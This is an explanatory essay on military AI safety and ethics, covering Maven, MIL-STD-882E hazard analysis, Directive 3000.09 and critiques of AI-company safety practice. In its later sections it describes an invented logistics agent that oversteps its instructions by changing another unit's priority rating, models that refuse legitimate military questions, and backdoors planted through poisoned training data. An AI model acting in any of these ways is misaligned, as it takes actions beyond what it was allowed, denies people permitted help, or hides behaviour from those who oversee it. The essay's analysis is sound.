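# Using AI safely and ethically in defence

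## What does it mean to use AI safely and ethically in defence?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from drafting personnel forms to steering a weapon in its last seconds of flight. Many armed forces have promised to use it safely, lawfully and ethically while adopting it as fast as they can. Most of the public record comes from the United States, so much of what outsiders know concerns the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025. Its best-known AI programme, Project Maven, began in 2017 as an experiment in helping analysts search drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes how it has since grown into a system for finding targets and planning strikes on them.

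### Three families of military AI

Office and analysis tools do work that any large employer would recognise. The Department of Defense opened GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial chatbots, in December 2025, at first with a military version of Google's Gemini. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reported that the platform had 1.7 million users when the Department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. A few weeks later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure. Most of the Department's work is unclassified and routine, in personnel, logistics and contracting. Mistakes in this work can also hurt people, but there is usually time to notice and correct them. For example, a model trained on old promotion records may repeat old prejudices.

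Decision-support systems sort information or recommend actions to a person who decides. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition software puts yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and another component proposes which weapon to assign to each target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is about 340 a day, but the count does not show how many were the right targets. The Department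 and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war when Newsmax published its account in April.

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Human Rights Watch (2023) traced the wording to the Department's 2012 directive on the subject. The 2023 revision drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person. The definition does not mention AI, because a weapon can also select its targets by fixed rules. It includes weapons that an operator is watching and could stop, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) noted.

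Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 is a borderline member of this family. Ukraine smuggled more than 100 drones into Russia and used them to attack bombers on their airfields. According to Current Affairs' *“AI Ethics” Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use*, remote pilots did most of the flying and the drones had an on-board targeting system as a backup if they lost the radio link, though the extent of the automation is unclear. A drone that selected an aircraft itself in that mode would meet the American definition, but one that only finished its dive at an aircraft the pilot had already chosen would not. Most drones in that war have been further from meeting it. Chris Deverell, a retired British general, said in the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast episode *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector* that for much of the war pilots steered the most common type by video,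 while many others flew to fixed coordinates.

The other guest on that episode, the Oxford ethicist Mariarosaria Taddeo, grades military uses by how much harm a mistake would do. Support work ranks lowest, followed by hostile action without physical force, such as a cyber operation, and then physical force. Deverell concluded that an army should be free to use a logistics tool that a civilian firm can legally use. But the grade depends on how the output is used, so a decision-support system belongs in the highest category when it outputs targets, even if it doesn't fire weapons.

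### What counts as unintended harm

Unlike a car, a weapon is built to do harm. A safe weapon is therefore one that does no unintended harm, and somebody has to define which harms are unintended. The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less serious. *AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019), a study for the US Navy, lists a wider range of harms, including the killing of friendly troops and civilians, collisions, and behaviour that sets off an escalation. A system can also harm its own side by failing to do its job.

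Lewis gives cases for most of these. In Iraq in 2003, a US Army Patriot air-defence system classed a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing at it, and the operator approved without checking the other information he had. The crew of the USS Vincennes misread the altitude and identification signal of an Iranian airliner and shot it down. Lewis illustrates escalation with a hypothetical aircraft that crosses a contested border because its software produced a result nobody had anticipated. Missions can also be harmed less visibly, as when some units in Iraq and Afghanistan kept using familiar equipment when better systems were available, because they did not fully understand what the new ones would do.

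These harms trade off against one another. If a target-recognition system flags only high-confidence matches, fewer civilians die by mistake, but more real threats go undetected and kill soldiers. A commander or a ministry has to choose the balance, because engineers cannot determine it by measuring the system more carefully.

An enemy can also cause a system to fail. The 2012 directive's list of causes of failure, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), includes coding errors and human error but also jamming, spoofing (sending false signals) and decoys. Software can therefore run exactly as written and still fail because an opponent has learned what fools it. This makes the risk harder to assess. Engineers' system-safety standards for weapons rate a hazard by its probability and severity, but *Weapons Systems Safety when Deploying AI Technology* (2021), a research summary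 for the US Navy, objects that such analysis assumes the probability stays the same over time, which it does not in naval operations.

### Does it work, is it permitted, should it be done?

Discussions of "responsible" military AI often conflate three questions. Safety concerns whether the system does what its users intend in the conditions they will face. Legality concerns whether the law permits a particular use. Ethics concerns whether to use the system that way at all, even where the law allows it. The Department of Defense separates these questions in its summary of the 2023 directive, which requires proof of performance under realistic conditions, adherence by users to the law of war, and consistency with the Department's ethical principles for AI.

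The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, binds the people who plan and carry out attacks, whatever tools they use. Three of its rules matter most for targeting.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. An attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one.

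Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for comparing the two, so each attack requires a judgement based on the information available at the time.

Precautions are the steps an attacker must take before and during an attack. They include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing the weapon and timing that will spare civilians most, giving warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

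Lewis also names military necessity, the principle that force must serve a legitimate military purpose. Taddeo uses it to explain what ethics adds, arguing that necessity cannot be absolute because it would then override distinction and proportionality, and that ethics is the work of finding the balance. Her account uses legal terms, which may be one reason people merge law and ethics. But some ethical disputes lie outside the legal rules. She says the debate on autonomous weapons has been stuck for over a decade between people who think such weapons will save soldiers' lives and people who think they violate human dignity. Evidence could disprove the first group's prediction, but better test results would not persuade the second group, who would object to a machine choosing whom to kill even if it never made a mistake.

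### An invented example: a tool that ranks buildings

Suppose an army headquarters has a tool that combines drone video with intercepted radio signals to score every building in a district by how likely it is to hide a rocket launcher. The tool shows the 20 highest-scoring buildings to a duty officer. The army requires at least 17 of the 20 to be correct, and in trials on a realistic range, 18 are. The tool therefore meets the army's safety requirement under those conditions.

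The third building on the officer's list does have a launcher in its garage, but 60 people are sheltering in the cellar. The tool doesn't account for them because its designers built it only to find launchers. If the officer orders a strike on the score alone, the attack may well be unlawful, even though the tool worked as designed. The civilian deaths could be excessive relative to the military value of destroying one launcher, and nobody took the feasible step of finding out who was inside.

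Suppose instead that the enemy starts parking plywood launchers in courtyards, and soon half of the tool's top 20 are decoys. The tool no longer meets the army's own standard, even though its code hasn't changed. The strikes can still be lawful, provided that officers check each building by other means and attack only what they reasonably believe to be a military objective, with acceptable risk to civilians. But the mission and the army's own troops suffer, because the real launchers keep firing while officers rule out the decoys.

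Suppose the army fixes the decoy problem and its officers check every target properly. The staff could prepare five strikes a day under the old methods, and with the tool they prepare fifty. Each strike is proportionate when an officer judges it on its own, but after two weeks several hundred civilians are dead. A commander could satisfy the lawyers about every attack and still conclude that this is the wrong way to fight. Another commander could accept the total but object that a family's home goes on a target list because of a score no one in the headquarters can explain. Lewis also raises that problem, and asks what standard of explanation a targeting decision should have to meet.

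Ethics can favour using the tool. Deverell complains that people discuss the risks of acting far more than the risks of not acting. If tired analysts working from maps pick the wrong building more often than the tool does, then leaving it switched off also gets people killed. Only trials that compare the analysts with the tool can settle whether they do.

### Safety in support of the main effort

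Armed forces buy AI to gain capability, and safety is secondary in that it supports this effort. Larry Lewis's September 2019 study for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, remains a useful account of how this looked from close by. The Department of Defense had just published its first AI strategy, which ranked safety high, making ethics and safety together one of its four lines of effort. Lewis wrote that in practice safety could still look like "the forgotten stepchild of ethics". An advisory board was drafting ethical principles and the Department's new AI centre was talking of hiring ethicists, but the Department had taken no comparable institutional steps on safety.

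His explanation is that "ethics" had become the word for every worry about military AI, and that ethicists are the wrong people to address some of those worries. Preventing a repeat of the Patriot shootdown takes engineers and people who know how operations run. In September he wrote that a focus on ethics would not satisfactorily address such problems; CNA, summarising the revised edition of October 2019, said only that it would "not necessarily" do so. He recommended, among other things, that the Navy make someone responsible for managing the risks of AI.

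Lewis credits the Department with slow, deliberate testing and legal reviews of weapons, which surprised technology experts used to releasing products quickly. He also argues that safety work improves capability, since commanders will not use a system they do not trust and may run into serious trouble with one they trust too much. By that reasoning, it is acceptable for safety to be secondary, but the arrangement comes under strain when a safety check would delay a system that commanders already want.

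The study is one analyst's early assessment, and the Department has since adopted its ethical principles and revised its directive. Its leaders have also put more emphasis on speed. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every member of the Department to start using AI immediately, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and the Department of the Navy has presented a strategy for an "AI-first" fleet that relies on rapid deployment. Neither fact proves that safety has become a lower priority. Cuts to safety work would be better evidence. According to an article that SoylentNews reposted, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, found in March 2026 that Hegseth had halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing and closed the Department's centre for protecting civilians.

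### Military use at the edge of the AI safety field

People who work on AI safety and ethics outside defence have treated military AI as a side issue. Conn (2025), in *The Role of "Everyone Else" in the International Effort Toward Responsible AI*, observes that most international discussions of AI governance leave out military uses. Some exclude them explicitly, and others avoid terms such as "weapons" and "defense". Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, noticed the same gap in the safety institutes and advisory bodies that democratic governments were setting up. In *AI and war*, she wants their work to include binding rules on military AI.

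In Current Affairs, an AI researcher makes a harsher version of the complaint. He argues that the field worries about chatbots helping "bad actors" but never counts the US military among them, and he blames military research money and Silicon Valley's worldview. The money exists, but he does not show that it caused the field's silence about the military. Nor was the field entirely silent, since more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. He also writes that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have little current military value, but by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was letting Maven's users query the system in ordinary language, according to Newsmax.

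That overlap is the best reason to think the separation is a mistake. Militaries build many of their systems from civilian technology, as Conn points out, so developers can't keep their work out of war by avoiding the subject. She also claims that armed forces are among the most cautious adopters of new systems and that civilian developers could learn from them. Many critics would resist that claim, and she grants that war can push weapons into use before anyone has tested them properly. The launch of GenAI.mil does not fit her claim very well. Staff found an unexplained pop-up on their screens urging them to use AI, and people in at least one senior army official's office wondered whether hackers had put it there. But GenAI.mil was an office chatbot, and its clumsy launch is weak evidence about how the same department handles weapons.

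## How does military AI safety differ from the safety work of AI companies?

Weapons engineers and researchers at AI companies both describe part of their work as safety. The engineers look for ways a particular system, such as a drone, could harm people nobody meant to harm. Researchers at AI companies work on models that people will use for purposes the company can't list in advance, and they try to make those models follow their developers' intentions and withhold dangerous help. Armed forces now need both kinds of work because they are building the companies' models into military systems.

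### System safety

System safety is the engineering discipline of finding hazards in a whole system, estimating their risk and reducing it to an accepted level. The US Department of Defense's standard for it is *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The Department amended it in September 2023, and GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in a catalogue of standards, lists the amended version as current. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May, still refers to edition E. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, told a defence-industry conference that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would prepare an edition F if the Department of Defense's standards council approved. Their briefing does not list the gaps, so it is unclear how many concern AI.

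The method has eight steps, but its core is to list the hazards, rate each one, reduce the risk and have a named official accept the remaining risk. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, which the standard defines as an event that results in "unintentional" death, injury or damage. Destroying the intended target therefore does not count as a mishap.

Engineers rate each possible mishap by severity and probability. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do significant and irreversible damage to the environment, or cost at least $10 million. At the other end of the scale, a Negligible mishap costs less than $100,000 and injures nobody badly enough to lose a day's work. Probability runs from Frequent down to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. There is also a level called Eliminated for hazards that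 no longer exist, and no amount of training, warning or protective equipment can earn it. The two ratings together give the risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
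| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

### A worked hazard: the wrong truck

A hypothetical drone carries a small bomb. The operator marks an enemy truck on a video screen, and the drone follows and attacks it. If the truck disappears behind trees, the drone's vision software searches for it and then resumes the attack. The safety engineers realise that the software could mistake a different truck, carrying the army's own soldiers, for the target, and they record this in the programme's hazard log.

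The severity is Catastrophic because the bomb could kill someone. After flight trials with dummy bombs, the engineers judge that the mishap will happen several times across the fleet. That matches the standard's description of Occasional, so the initial risk is High.

The standard does not let them rely on that estimate alone. Engineers can predict how often a bolt will break because they have records of similar bolts, but most software is specific to one application and has no such history. They must therefore also rate how much control the software has. The rating and the severity together determine how thoroughly they must check it:

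| Software control category | What the software does | Checks if the mishap could be Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no means of detecting a fault and stepping in safely | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | Same as category 1 |
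| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test in depth |
| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor provides safety information | None |

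The drone's operator can watch the final dive but has only two seconds to react, so the engineers put the software in category 1. If the programme skips any of the required checks, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager must then either pay for the checks or make a formal case for accepting a High risk.

Machine learning makes the code check less useful. A vision model's behaviour comes mostly from millions of numbers that it learned in training, and an engineer who reads them will not find out what the drone will mistake for a truck. The Department of Defense's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* describes further guidance that sets out principles for managing, designing and operating unmanned systems, and assesses the state of AI and autonomy.

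The standard ranks ways of reducing risk by how well they work, with removing the hazard at the top. The army could delete the search function, so that the drone breaks off its attack whenever it loses the truck. But then the drone would be little use in wooded country, where the army wants to fly it. The standard allows the army to keep the function for such a reason, because it calls for the lowest acceptable risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance".

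The engineers can still change the design so the software searches only a small area for one second. They can also add a separate circuit that blocks the bomb unless the truck is near where it should be. An alarm that tells the operator the drone has lost its target ranks next. Training and procedures, such as a ban on using the drone near friendly troops, rank last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone when a mishap could be Catastrophic or Critical.

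The army restricts the search, adds the blocking circuit and lengthens the dive to give the operator time to abort. New trials support a rating of Remote, which lowers the risk to Serious. Further work might lower it to Medium, but a hazard that can kill cannot be rated below that unless the engineers eliminate it. The longer dive may also move the software into category 2, although the required checks stay the same.

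An official must now sign to accept the drone's risk. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, a programme manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks require acceptance at the level of a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks require acceptance by the top acquisition official of the military service or the Department. The future users' representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. In the drone's case, an official at programme executive officer level signs after the flying units' representative agrees. If accident reports later show that the drone confuses trucks more often than expected, an official must also sign for the revised risk.

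The wrong truck might also belong to a farmer. The 2012 text already told programmes to consider harm to the public, but the 2023 amendment made civilian harm explicit. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) traces the change to the Department's action plan on civilian harm. The plan called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features that protect civilians, such as a way to abort an attack after launch, which the drone has.

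Even so, no one in the process represents the farmer. Everyone who signs belongs to the organisation that wants the drone. The standard also defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the responsible official is willing to accept without further reduction, so it sets no limit on the number of wrong trucks.

### What AI companies do

Frontier companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, do most of their safety work on the model itself. A company first trains a model to predict text, then uses alignment training to shape how it responds. People or other models compare sample answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of the preferred kind. Part of this training teaches the model to refuse some requests, such as a stranger's request for help making a bomb.

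Before releasing a model, AI companies have employees and outside testers try to get harmful answers out of it, a practice called red-teaming. They use the results to strengthen the model's safeguards. Companies also test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds for such capabilities and require stronger protection when a model reaches one. The companies write these policies themselves and can revise them.

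A supplier's usage policy also limits by contract what customers may do with the model. The company can quickly rewrite those terms for a particular customer. Refusals are harder to change because they are part of the model's behaviour, and the model may keep refusing a request that the new contract allows.

| | Military system safety | AI company practice |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition in a particular system that could cause unintended death, injury or damage | A harmful answer, a capability that someone could misuse, or a model that acts against its developers' intentions |
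| Acceptable level | A risk level from the matrix that the responsible official will accept | A threshold in the company's policy, usually in words |
| Evidence | Hazard analysis, design reviews and trials in the intended setting | Red-teaming, capability tests and benchmarks, mostly on the model alone |
| Who accepts the risk | A named official, senior enough for the level of risk | The company's management |
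| What counts as failure | Unintended harm, including harm that follows when a system does not work | Harmful help or behaviour the developers did not intend; needless refusals are also a defect |

The right-hand column describes safety work on models in general. A company that builds a complete weapon for the Department also does the work in the middle column if its contract requires the standard.

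### How safe is safe enough?

Neither column covers where an acceptable level of risk should come from. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which researches the AI industry, look for an answer in the work of Chauncey Starr. Starr was a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and later helped create the numerical analysis of risk.

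Starr distinguished estimating how many people a technology is likely to kill from deciding how many deaths are acceptable, two tasks that engineers and officials often treat as one. Experts can make the estimate, but he thought that in a democracy they should not decide what is acceptable. The risk threshold, the level above which a system must be changed or not used, follows from society's tolerance for risk.

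His proposal for nuclear power is an example of a risk threshold. As Khlaaf and Myers West quote him, he proposed an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year per million people, which is similar to the everyday risks people accept. He also proposed a design target of 10⁻⁸, about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. In a country of 100 million people, the upper limit would mean 10,000 deaths a year and the design target would mean one. The quotation also gives the design target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which is ten times the 0.01 that 10⁻⁸ implies.

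Engineers can also set a threshold for one part of a system. Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of safety integrity levels, a scale for how reliably a protective function must work. At level 3, the function can fail in between 0.01% and 0.1% of the cases where it is needed. If the drone's blocking circuit had to meet that level, it could let through at most one in every 1,000 wrong attacks that it should have stopped. Engineers would then know what they had to prove, although proving it would take many trials.

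No democratic body has set such figures for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the companies have filled the gap with their own judgement. The companies both estimate the danger and decide how much of it is acceptable, two tasks Starr wanted to keep separate. This description is fair, because each company writes and applies its own policy and can change it.

The view that defence is where democratic thresholds survive is harder to accept. Its proponents themselves report that Starr thought military organisations, like autocratic governments, give too much weight to the welfare of the whole and too little to the individual. In his example, people who hold individual values think it is worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to lose one day each, although the total number of days is the same. Under MIL-STD-882E, the public isn't asked to make that choice or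 any other, and acquisition officials decide which risks to accept. Defence is subject to democratic oversight, but the standard contains no publicly agreed limit on deaths that a ministry could apply to a targeting model.

### "Safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and Myers West mainly argue that AI companies have given established safety terms weaker meanings. They call this "safety revisionism", and they think it matters most in defence, where an official may see a familiar term and assume that the work it traditionally refers to has been done.

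Khlaaf and Myers West's clearest example is the safety case, which in engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Engineers set the safety threshold first, then use the case to show that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's framework, as they quote it, reverses this order by using a safety case to set the target for robustness. Anthropic's policy used the term "affirmative case" for an argument that a model would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a large catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West object that the policy gave no numbers and did not define undermining or catastrophe. The companies may have changed this wording since, but the objection still applies to any policy that leaves such words undefined, because nobody can check whether a model has met it.

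Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to see whether its defenders notice and respond. AI companies use the term for attempts to provoke bad answers from a model. These attempts can find real problems, but they don't test whether a headquarters would notice that its targeting software had gone wrong. They add that researchers have repeatedly broken the safeguards that companies build from the results.

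Some argue that the meaning of "safety" has changed. Alignment research examines whether a model pursues the right goals, whereas system safety also covers what could go wrong while a system pursues the right goal. For example, a drone can follow the wrong truck while pursuing exactly the goal its operator intended, and an alignment test would not necessarily find anything wrong with it.

Khlaaf and Myers West see the effects in the Department of Defense's own work. Its Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence, tested broad capabilities instead of following traditional safety practice. It ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They claim that the usual military procedures would easily have revealed the models' risks. That is plausible for some hazards, but nobody compared the two approaches. They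 also quote a warning from the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases", so at least some senior officials were not misled by the companies' vocabulary.

The paper is less persuasive about motives. It presents the new meanings as a way to speed up military adoption, though it allows in one passage that the weakening may be unintentional. The quotations show that the definitions differ, but not that anyone changed them to sell models to armed forces. Researchers who worry about a model's goals may have used an everyday word for a different problem.

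Another disagreement is over whether average human performance should be the threshold for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West reject that threshold because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. A targeting model that makes fewer mistakes than an analyst could still make a terrible one that no analyst would. But a headquarters choosing between the two still needs to compare them, and it can consider human performance without making it the only standard.

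### The problem of the general-purpose model

The companies can fairly answer part of this criticism by pointing out that hazard analysis needs a system, a user and a setting, while a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The same model might explain the rules on leave in one office and translate intercepted phone calls in another. Until somebody decides what the model is for, nobody can estimate how likely it is to get the wrong person killed. Developers therefore have good reason to test for things that would matter in many uses, such as a tendency to deceive people or an ability to help with biological weapons.

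Numbers would also be hard to justify because there is no record of model-caused catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Failure rates are similarly hard to establish for ordinary software, so MIL-STD-882E requires more checks when software has more control and could do more harm. A company policy that requires stronger safeguards for a more dangerous capability follows similar logic, so the two methods are closer than the phrase "safety revisionism" suggests.

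Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability tests can be useful, but they argue that someone must still assess each use. They compare this with aviation, where no test covers vehicles in general and authorities approve each aircraft design against specific requirements. By the same reasoning, a commander can learn little from a model's high score on general puzzles about how well it finds targets.

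In its war in Gaza, for example, the Israeli military used an algorithm to estimate how many civilians an attack might affect, based on data from nearby phone towers. According to a Washington Post report, the algorithm made no allowance for phones that were switched off or children without phones. A general benchmark would not reveal this flaw, but an engineer would find it by asking how the estimate is made and who could be missing from it.

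The reply explains why developers need some new methods, but it does not justify treating a developer's test results as proof that a ministry's own system is safe. The standard already covers commercial software that a programme buys and reuses. It would be sensible for the company to test the model and the ministry to assess the system around it.

That division is difficult in practice. If a model controls something that could kill people, the standard's most demanding checks include examining the model's design and code, which the supplier may not want to hand over. The supplier may also replace the model with a new version after the ministry has assessed it. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that secrecy makes both problems worse, because companies protect their models as trade secrets and militaries classify how they use them.

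### Shared concerns

People in both fields care about reliability, but they may describe the same fault differently. A company may regard poor Arabic translation as a weakness to fix in the next version. In a system that uses intercepted calls to identify targets, it could get someone killed. Khlaaf and Myers West say that Israeli forces used general-purpose models for this purpose despite evidence of the models' poor accuracy in Arabic.

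Tampered training data is another shared concern. Developers train models on public web pages, where an attacker can plant material to influence what a model learns. The model might then behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase or image. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that commercial and military models are not properly separated, so a weakness in the civilian product can carry over into a military system. A company's chatbot could leak customers' data, while an army's recognition software could fail to detect any vehicle with a certain mark on its roof.

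The concerns also overlap in AI agents, which are models that can take actions on a computer as well as answer questions. For example, an agent that an army uses to order spare parts might find that it can change another unit's priority rating, and do so to get its own parts sooner. An alignment researcher would ask why the agent went beyond its instructions. A safety engineer would list the behaviour as a hazard and remove the agent's access to the ratings. Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss much of the discussion of models with harmful intentions as speculation, but the engineer can restrict the agent without settling what it intended.

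A reporting scheme proposed for the Department of Defense would bring these concerns together. According to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, the draft would let staff and contractors report an AI system that causes unintended harm, performs materially worse or operates outside its approved guardrails, as well as weaknesses that might lead to unauthorised behaviour. An agent's unexpected action could therefore count as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

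### When a refusal is a malfunction

The two fields conflict most directly over refusals. A public chatbot usually can't tell who is asking. Someone who asks how a militia builds its roadside bombs could be a bomb-disposal sergeant or a future bomber. A company that serves millions of strangers therefore has good reason to refuse some honest users to stop a few dangerous ones.

An army knows who its users are, and it may have bought a model to answer questions about bombs. If a sergeant asks one while standing next to a bomb, a refusal could contribute to a death. MIL-STD-882E calls a function safety-critical if its failure to operate would directly result in a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. An army that relied on the model this heavily would have to treat a refusal as a hazard, as it would a radio failure.

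*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public and three military models on military questions written by US Army and special-forces veterans, and found refusal rates as high as 98.2%. The test was built around sensitive subjects, so this figure does not show how often models refuse soldiers' requests in everyday work. The paper advocates that closed military models refuse nothing.

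That goal goes too far if it means removing every limit. A soldier's request can still be unlawful or unwise, and an enemy might capture a logged-in laptop. Refusal can also be the correct result. If an officer asks a targeting tool to recommend a strike and the tool has no recent information about civilians in the building, it should be able to withhold a recommendation and show what information is missing.

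Using system safety, the army could treat such a refusal as a requirement. It would specify when the tool must answer and when it must decline, test both, and record errors in either direction as failures. It would also need other barriers, such as access controls and a person who checks the target, because trained refusals are too easy to defeat to be the only protection. A supplier and a ministry could agree on this engineering and still disagree about which requests the tool should decline.

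## What have defence ministries promised?

The US Department of Defense, the UK Ministry of Defence and NATO have each published ethical principles for military AI. The lists are similar, but they differ in what they require. Some commitments come with a named official and a duty to keep evidence, while others come with neither.

### The American principles

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five principles for AI that its advisory board had drafted. "Responsible" means staff use appropriate judgement and care and remain answerable for the AI they build and use. "Equitable" means the Department takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias. "Traceable" means staff understand the technology well enough for their jobs, and developers use auditable methods, data and documentation. "Reliable" means the AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the Department tests it within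 those uses throughout its life. "Governable" means the AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

An inspector could check some of these promises, such as whether a system has an off switch. But "deliberate steps" against bias could mean anything from an afternoon's work to a year's, and the principles don't specify who must decide whether a project has done enough.

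The Department tried to close that gap in June 2022 with an implementation plan that required its offices to carry out tasks in governance, testing, buying and training. In November 2023 it added a voluntary Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of questions and software tools that help project teams find risks and record what they did about them.

### Directive 3000.09 and human judgement

The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons has more force, because it can require high-level approval for a weapons programme. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted by the Associated Press in *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

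The US defence department's directive on autonomous weapons promises less than many people assume. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which analyses the 2012 version, points out that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a person who must act before each attack goes ahead. A commander can instead exercise judgement beforehand, by deciding where, when and against what to launch.

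The phrase "appropriate levels" also has no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. That is a fair reason, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while planners may study a headquarters for days before they strike it. But someone still has to decide what the standard requires of each weapon.

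The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must approve it again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

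Some weapons are exempt from senior review, including certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships. The most important exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected. This could determine whether the weapon needs senior review.

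A weapon's category also depends on how a military uses it. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but its operators have had to approve each attack. If that procedure changed, the same drone could fall into a different category.

The 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles and a flowchart for the review, but it still forbade no type of weapon, as Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) observed. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) accepts that the Department is serious about having a process, but calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The record of past reviews would help to settle that disagreement, but a spokesperson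 told DefenseScoop that the Department could not discuss the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often, if ever, the officials have refused a weapon.

### The British case against early limits

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) introduced the UK's own five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The policy statement also argues for treating safety as part of delivering a capability.

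The ministry compares AI with electricity. People planning a major electrical system start with what they want it to achieve. They don't usually begin by debating whether something electrical can be safe, because engineers deal with safety in design, manufacture, use and disposal. The ministry wants to plan AI the same way. It argues that safe and responsible outcomes are "a function of Defence-wide processes", and that limits planners set for themselves at the start would risk being arbitrary, restrictive and soon out of date.

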